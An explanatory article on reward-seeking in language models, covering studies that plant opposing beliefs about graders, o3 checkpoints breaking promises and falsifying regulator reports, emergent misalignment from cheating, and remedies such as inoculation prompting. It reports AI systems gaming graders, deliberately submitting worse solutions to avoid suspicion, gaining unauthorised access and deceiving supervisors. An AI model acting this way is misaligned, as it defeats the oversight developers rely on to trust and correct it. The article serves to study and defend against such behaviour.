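Reward hacking describes what a model does, while reward-seeking concerns why it does it. A reward-seeking model has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates the two with examples like these:

| | Doesn't consider the grader | Acts on beliefs about the grader |
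|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Solves a coding task without thinking about its score | Considers faking the tests, expects a grader to notice, and solves the task |
| Exploits a flaw | Drives a boat in circles | Fakes the tests because it expects a higher score |

The boat program had no concept of a grader, so it hacked its reward without aiming to get reward. A model that solves the task only because it expects to be checked looks just like an honest one while it is being checked, but its behaviour could change once it concludes that the grader is absent or easy to fool.

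Meinke thinks the Hugging Face break-in shows this danger. Training surely never rewarded breaking into that company, so the agents can't have just repeated a rewarded habit. Meinke argues that they had a general aim of scoring well and worked out a new way to pursue it. This is a plausible reading of one incident, but a strong drive to complete the task could also have led to the break-in.

In a discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one commenter doubts that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would tamper with its own reward mechanism if it could. The commenter thinks o3 wants to solve the task, and only in certain coding contexts, but still expects that more training of this sort could make capable models pursue something close to reward, with similar risks. The disagreement is partly about how general the model's goal is, since a model can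 care about passing a particular check without caring about reward in general. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

Some models have written out such considerations. In one test, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but attached data showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model chose to satisfy the grader. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

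Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, though, because a model can act on a belief without stating it. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

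### Planting opposite beliefs

To measure reward-seeking without relying on what a model writes, researchers can change its beliefs about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wasn't enough, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. When they tried it, one model ignored the stated preference because it took the statement for a trap.

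They planted the beliefs through next-token training instead. For each belief, a language model wrote fake news articles, company memos, textbooks and other documents set in a world where the belief was true. In one set, OpenAI's grader might favour list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while in another, OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. Each belief took about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model complying, so the trained model had no example to imitate.

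The team needed two conflicting beliefs because the model's behaviour would be ambiguous with only one. A model told only that the grader likes comprehensions might reasonably infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership started using comprehensions after reading that European law favoured them, because it inferred that the leadership must support the law. Giving the grader and another party opposing preferences rules out this explanation.

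For each comparison, the researchers trained two copies of the same model. In one, the grader wanted comprehensions and the other party wanted loops, and in the other copy they swapped the preferences. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants comprehensions) − logit R(other party wants comprehensions)

where logit R means log[R / (1 − R)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit prevents a behaviour that is already very common or very rare from hiding the effect, since a rate that starts at 95% can rise by only five points.

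To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users wanted loops. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The team thinks this version had learned its role least well, and notes that the original model already favoured the grader.

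### Promises in the o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. None had received safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. The team tested three neutral choices of coding style and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to all planted beliefs. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others.

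A more troubling experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but breaking the promise let it complete a coding task. One copy of each version had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had read the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

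| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke fewer promises when the leadership wanted the task finished, whereas a model following its developers would have broken more. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late.

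The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that they made the model dishonest. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty lowered its rate to 9%. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, whichever party favoured it. The figures are therefore better evidence of how strongly the late version responds to what it has been told the grader rewards than of how often it would lie in ordinary use.

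The same measure was also higher for models that had learned to cheat. On the list-comprehension test, the average shift towards the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to hack its rewards. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the corresponding figures were 2 and 15 points.

It is unclear whether safety training reduces what the late version of o3 had learned or only hides it. In comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who examined o3's reasoning at the end of its capability training calls this the biggest open question, but is confident that later training doesn't completely undo what the model learned.

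### No such effect in OLMo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from a training course in AI safety research, failed to reproduce the result on OLMo 3. This is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. The project planted opposing beliefs in the same way and found no sign that this training had made the model a reward-seeker.

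The two studies examined very different training. Højmark and colleagues followed OpenAI's o3 through a large capability run without safety training and could compare four versions of it. OLMo 3 went through preference training before training on verifiable rewards, and that second stage was probably much smaller than o3's. The OLMo 3 project also trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, whereas OpenAI adjusted all of o3's parameters. Adapters alone can't explain the missing effect, since the gpt-oss-120b experiments also used them and found large shifts.

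*Physics of RL* suggests another possible reason. In its toy mathematical model, reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training covers a wider range of tasks. A trick that suits one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind, but considering what the grader will check can help on all of them. If there are 100 kinds of task, each rewarded ten times, and every reward multiplies the odds of a successful habit by 1.01, the odds of a habit that helps on only one kind rise by about 10%, while the odds of a habit that helps on all of them rise about 21,000-fold. In the model, enough variety can therefore make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

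If this is right, OLMo 3's training may have been too narrow or too short for reward-seeking to become dominant. But nobody has tested that explanation on the two models, and a null result could also mean that OLMo 3 didn't absorb the planted beliefs well enough to act on them. Even the o3 team found that its models rarely recalled the documents in some environments. The evidence so far shows only that reward training can produce reward-seeking.

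### How cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task may also start to misbehave on unrelated ones. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that training a model to hack its rewards also increased harmful behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Related studies found the same effect after training on other narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code. The models gave harmful advice, deceived people or sabotaged safety research. Anthropic reported similar results in August 2026.

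One explanation is that a model's training text contains many kinds of characters, and a person who cheats on tests is more likely than average to lie about other things. If rewards make cheating more probable, the smallest change to the network that does this may be to strengthen its representation of such a character, which would affect its behaviour everywhere. This fits the earlier finding that models use similar internal features for unrelated texts, so an update on one prompt changes answers to others.

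*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found the effect in some runs outside a large company's training system. One of the models that misbehaved most was a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that the researchers had trained on synthetic documents describing the possible cheats. Describing the cheats in the prompt produced more extreme individual cases, but some of the document-trained models misbehaved more often overall. In one comparison, misbehaviour beyond the cheating itself was more common when the model reasoned openly about its cheat.

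An OLMo model could learn broader misbehaviour from cheating, even though ordinary reward training didn't make OLMo 3 measurably reward-seeking. These results are compatible because the cheating experiments both gave the model knowledge of the exploits and rewarded it for using them.

### How good conduct spreads

The effects of rewarding good behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built realistic conversations for *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study OpenAI published in June 2026. The conversations centre on 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and cover 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each has criteria for a good answer. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier really exists, and the criteria reward the model for plainly withdrawing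 the claim.

The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computation. One used only standard reward training, while the other had 5% of its data replaced with these conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and usefulness, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

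To check whether the improvement depended on the tests resembling the training data, the team restricted the 5% to conversations about health. A model trained this way still improved on 17 tests outside health, including tests of cheating in code and deception in written reasoning. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health and mental-health tests.

These gains don't show why the model behaved better. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that seeks reward could also score highly on alignment tests, by recognising what a grader would reward. Rewarding honesty in 12 fields could teach a model to value honesty, or only that graders reward it. Attempts to undo the training provide better evidence. After both models had been fine-tuned to give bad medical answers, the one trained on the beneficial conversations kept more of its good behaviour.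 It was also harder to steer towards harm with prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues say they haven't yet isolated the cause of this resistance.

An outside replication, *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), got mixed results. Samyani and Jozdien trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps on data they had generated. The model improved on fields left out of training and on general alignment tests, and became harder to steer with hostile prompts. The gains were much weaker on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, or that the models had less room to improve.

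### Measuring what selects a trait

These experiments show that a trait became more common, but not which part of the training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for studying this question. Earlier work mostly relied on verbal arguments, whereas the framework expresses the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reward training as measurable quantities. The researchers, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it across several training set-ups. They hope it will let developers change the cause of an unwanted trait instead of suppressing its symptoms.

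A simplified calculation shows why causes matter. Suppose a share p of answers has some trait, and these answers earn r₁ on average while the rest earn r₀. If training weights each answer by its reward, the share after one round is

p r₁ / [p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀]

and it changes by

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / average reward

The trait therefore spreads whenever answers with it score higher, whatever the reason. Say that 20% of a model's answers discuss the grader in their reasoning, and that they earn 0.70 against 0.46 for the others. After one round, the share is 27.6%. Here are two situations with exactly these rewards:

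| Why answers that discuss the grader score higher | Share after one round | Share if the tests caught every cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Half of them cheat successfully, against a tenth of the others, and honest answers of both kinds pass 40% of the time | 27.6% | 12.2% |
| Nobody cheats, but they read the task's requirements more carefully | 27.6% | 27.6% |

Repairing the tests would shrink the trait in the first situation but not in the second, where the trait really helps the model solve the task. The trait's growth looks the same in both, so a developer would have to measure where the extra reward comes from before choosing a remedy.

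The formula leaves out some complications of real training. Updates on one prompt can make a trait more common in answers to unrelated prompts. GRPO also compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't reinforce a trait just for appearing mostly on easy tasks.

### Weighing the remedies

Repairing the tasks is the most direct remedy, because it removes the reward for cheating and so keeps the model from learning a habit that might spread. Developers can add tests, correct faulty ones and drop tasks that no honest solution can pass. In the train puzzles, they could check answers on new trains, so that an answer listing only each train's direction would fail. But developers can only repair the flaws they find, and Rajan's comparison of two Claude models suggests that stronger models find more flaws. A new generation of models may therefore learn to cheat on tasks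 that were adequate for the previous one.

Better graders can catch cheats that the tests miss, but a partial improvement may not be enough. Suppose a cheat earns 1 if it goes undetected and 0 if it is caught, while honest attempts earn 1 in 10% of cases. Cheating then earns more on average unless the grader catches at least 90% of cheats. If a caught cheat instead loses a point, the threshold falls to 45%. Either way, training favours the cheats that the grader is worst at catching. Better graders also can't distinguish an honest model from one that cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught, because both behave well whenever the grader is reliable.

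Some developers have therefore considered penalising the reasoning that leads to a cheat. Google reported in October 2026 that penalising shortcuts in a model's written reasoning made the model mention them less often, but didn't necessarily make it take fewer. Such a penalty can deprive developers of one of their best ways of noticing a problem. The reasoning remains more useful as evidence if developers read it without scoring it, although they will still miss anything the model doesn't write down.

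Another approach, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions instead of the reward. Developers add a line to the training prompt that permits the cheat, for example by saying that special code for the tests is fine in this exercise. The model may still cheat during training, but it is now following instructions. Developers hope that the model will stop cheating when they later remove the permission, and that it won't have learned to see itself as a cheat in general. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes this as giving the rewarded behaviour a harmless motive, so that training no longer strengthens the harmful one.

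Puria also warns that the model might become a stronger reward-seeker that has learned to associate cheating with certain kinds of environment, and developers can't yet check which motive the training reinforced. Højmark and colleagues agree that inoculation prompting helps only partly and cite a 2026 study in which it still led to unwanted behaviour. Since inoculation prompting leaves the cheat in place, it is most useful as a second line of defence, for flaws that developers suspect but can't find.

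Another option is to remove information about graders from the training text. Puria would do this for specific test environments, since a model that can't recognise an environment has less chance to tailor its behaviour to it. Puria is more doubtful about removing general knowledge of how training works. Current models seem to be most literal and score-chasing on tasks that a program will grade, and to try harder to understand what a person meant when a person will judge the result. Puria raises the possibility that a model that could no longer tell these situations apart might treat people the way it treats automatic graders.
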